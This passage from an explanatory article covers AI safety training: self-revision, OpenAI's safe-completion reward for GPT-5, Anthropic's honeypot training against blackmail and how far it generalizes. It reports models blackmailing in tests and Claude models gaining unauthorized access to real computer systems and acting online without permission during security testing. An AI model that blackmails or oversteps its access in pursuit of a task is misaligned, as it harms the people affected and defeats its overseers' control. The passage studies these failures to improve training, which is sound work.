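The experiments also suggest a possible weakness of self-revision. If a model's answers carry its habits even when they contain no visible fault, revising them may leave some of those habits in place. A reviser from another model family might remove more of them but would bring habits of its own. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the student's blackmail rate tended to follow that of the model that had written the answers, and was generally higher than that model's rate.

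### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in GPT-5

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, in which fine-tuning "instills the correct initial behavior" and reinforcement learning refines it. The method extends deliberative alignment and produces its fine-tuning examples in much the same way. The model learns three responses, rather than just complying or refusing: a direct answer, a safe answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives.

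During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the safety of a response, s, and another its helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Helpfulness here includes offering useful alternatives when the model can't fulfill a request. Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a refusal with good alternatives scores 1 and 0.5, and a clearly harmful answer scores 0 for safety. The rewards are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0. In the earlier example, explained and flat refusals earned the same reward, so the model settled on whichever it already gave more often. With OpenAI's formula, the model would settle on explained refusals even if it started out giving them 10% of the time and flat ones 30%. Fine-tuning would still save time, but the team would depend on it less to prevent evasive responses.

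Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal model, and its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The two models differed in both stages of safety training, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't test OpenAI's account of what fine-tuning contributes. The ablation in the company's earlier work on deliberative alignment did test that account.

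### How far the training generalizes

The advice dataset generalized better than the honeypot data, which makes it more useful against misconduct that nobody thought to test. It matched the larger honeypot dataset's result with 1/28 as many tokens, although its conversations did not resemble the tests. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, where training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment.

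Production models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar honeypots. Later models may have seen descriptions of the test in pre-training, since Anthropic had published it by then. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were pre-trained before the test was published, so those results are more trustworthy than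 the production scores.

Reinforcement learning can also generalize better with more varied data. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to use. Mixing in these versions gave a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on the honeypots. So reinforcement learning, like the supervised stage, can help correct the gap that they blame for the problem.

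Another of their measurements suggests that the lessons remain partly superficial. A model trained on the constitution answers differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Fine-tuning on high-quality answers in line with the constitution did not close this gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December. He warns that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, which the researchers tested on three honeypots and one broader assessment. But a model that gives principled advice may not act on the same principles in every setting.

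Real incidents are consistent with these results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In a fourth case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

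The willingness to do harm for the sake of a task is close to what the honeypots are meant to detect. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so Mythos 5 probably received this training. Nobody can tell whether the training failed or prevented worse behavior without a version of the same model trained without it.
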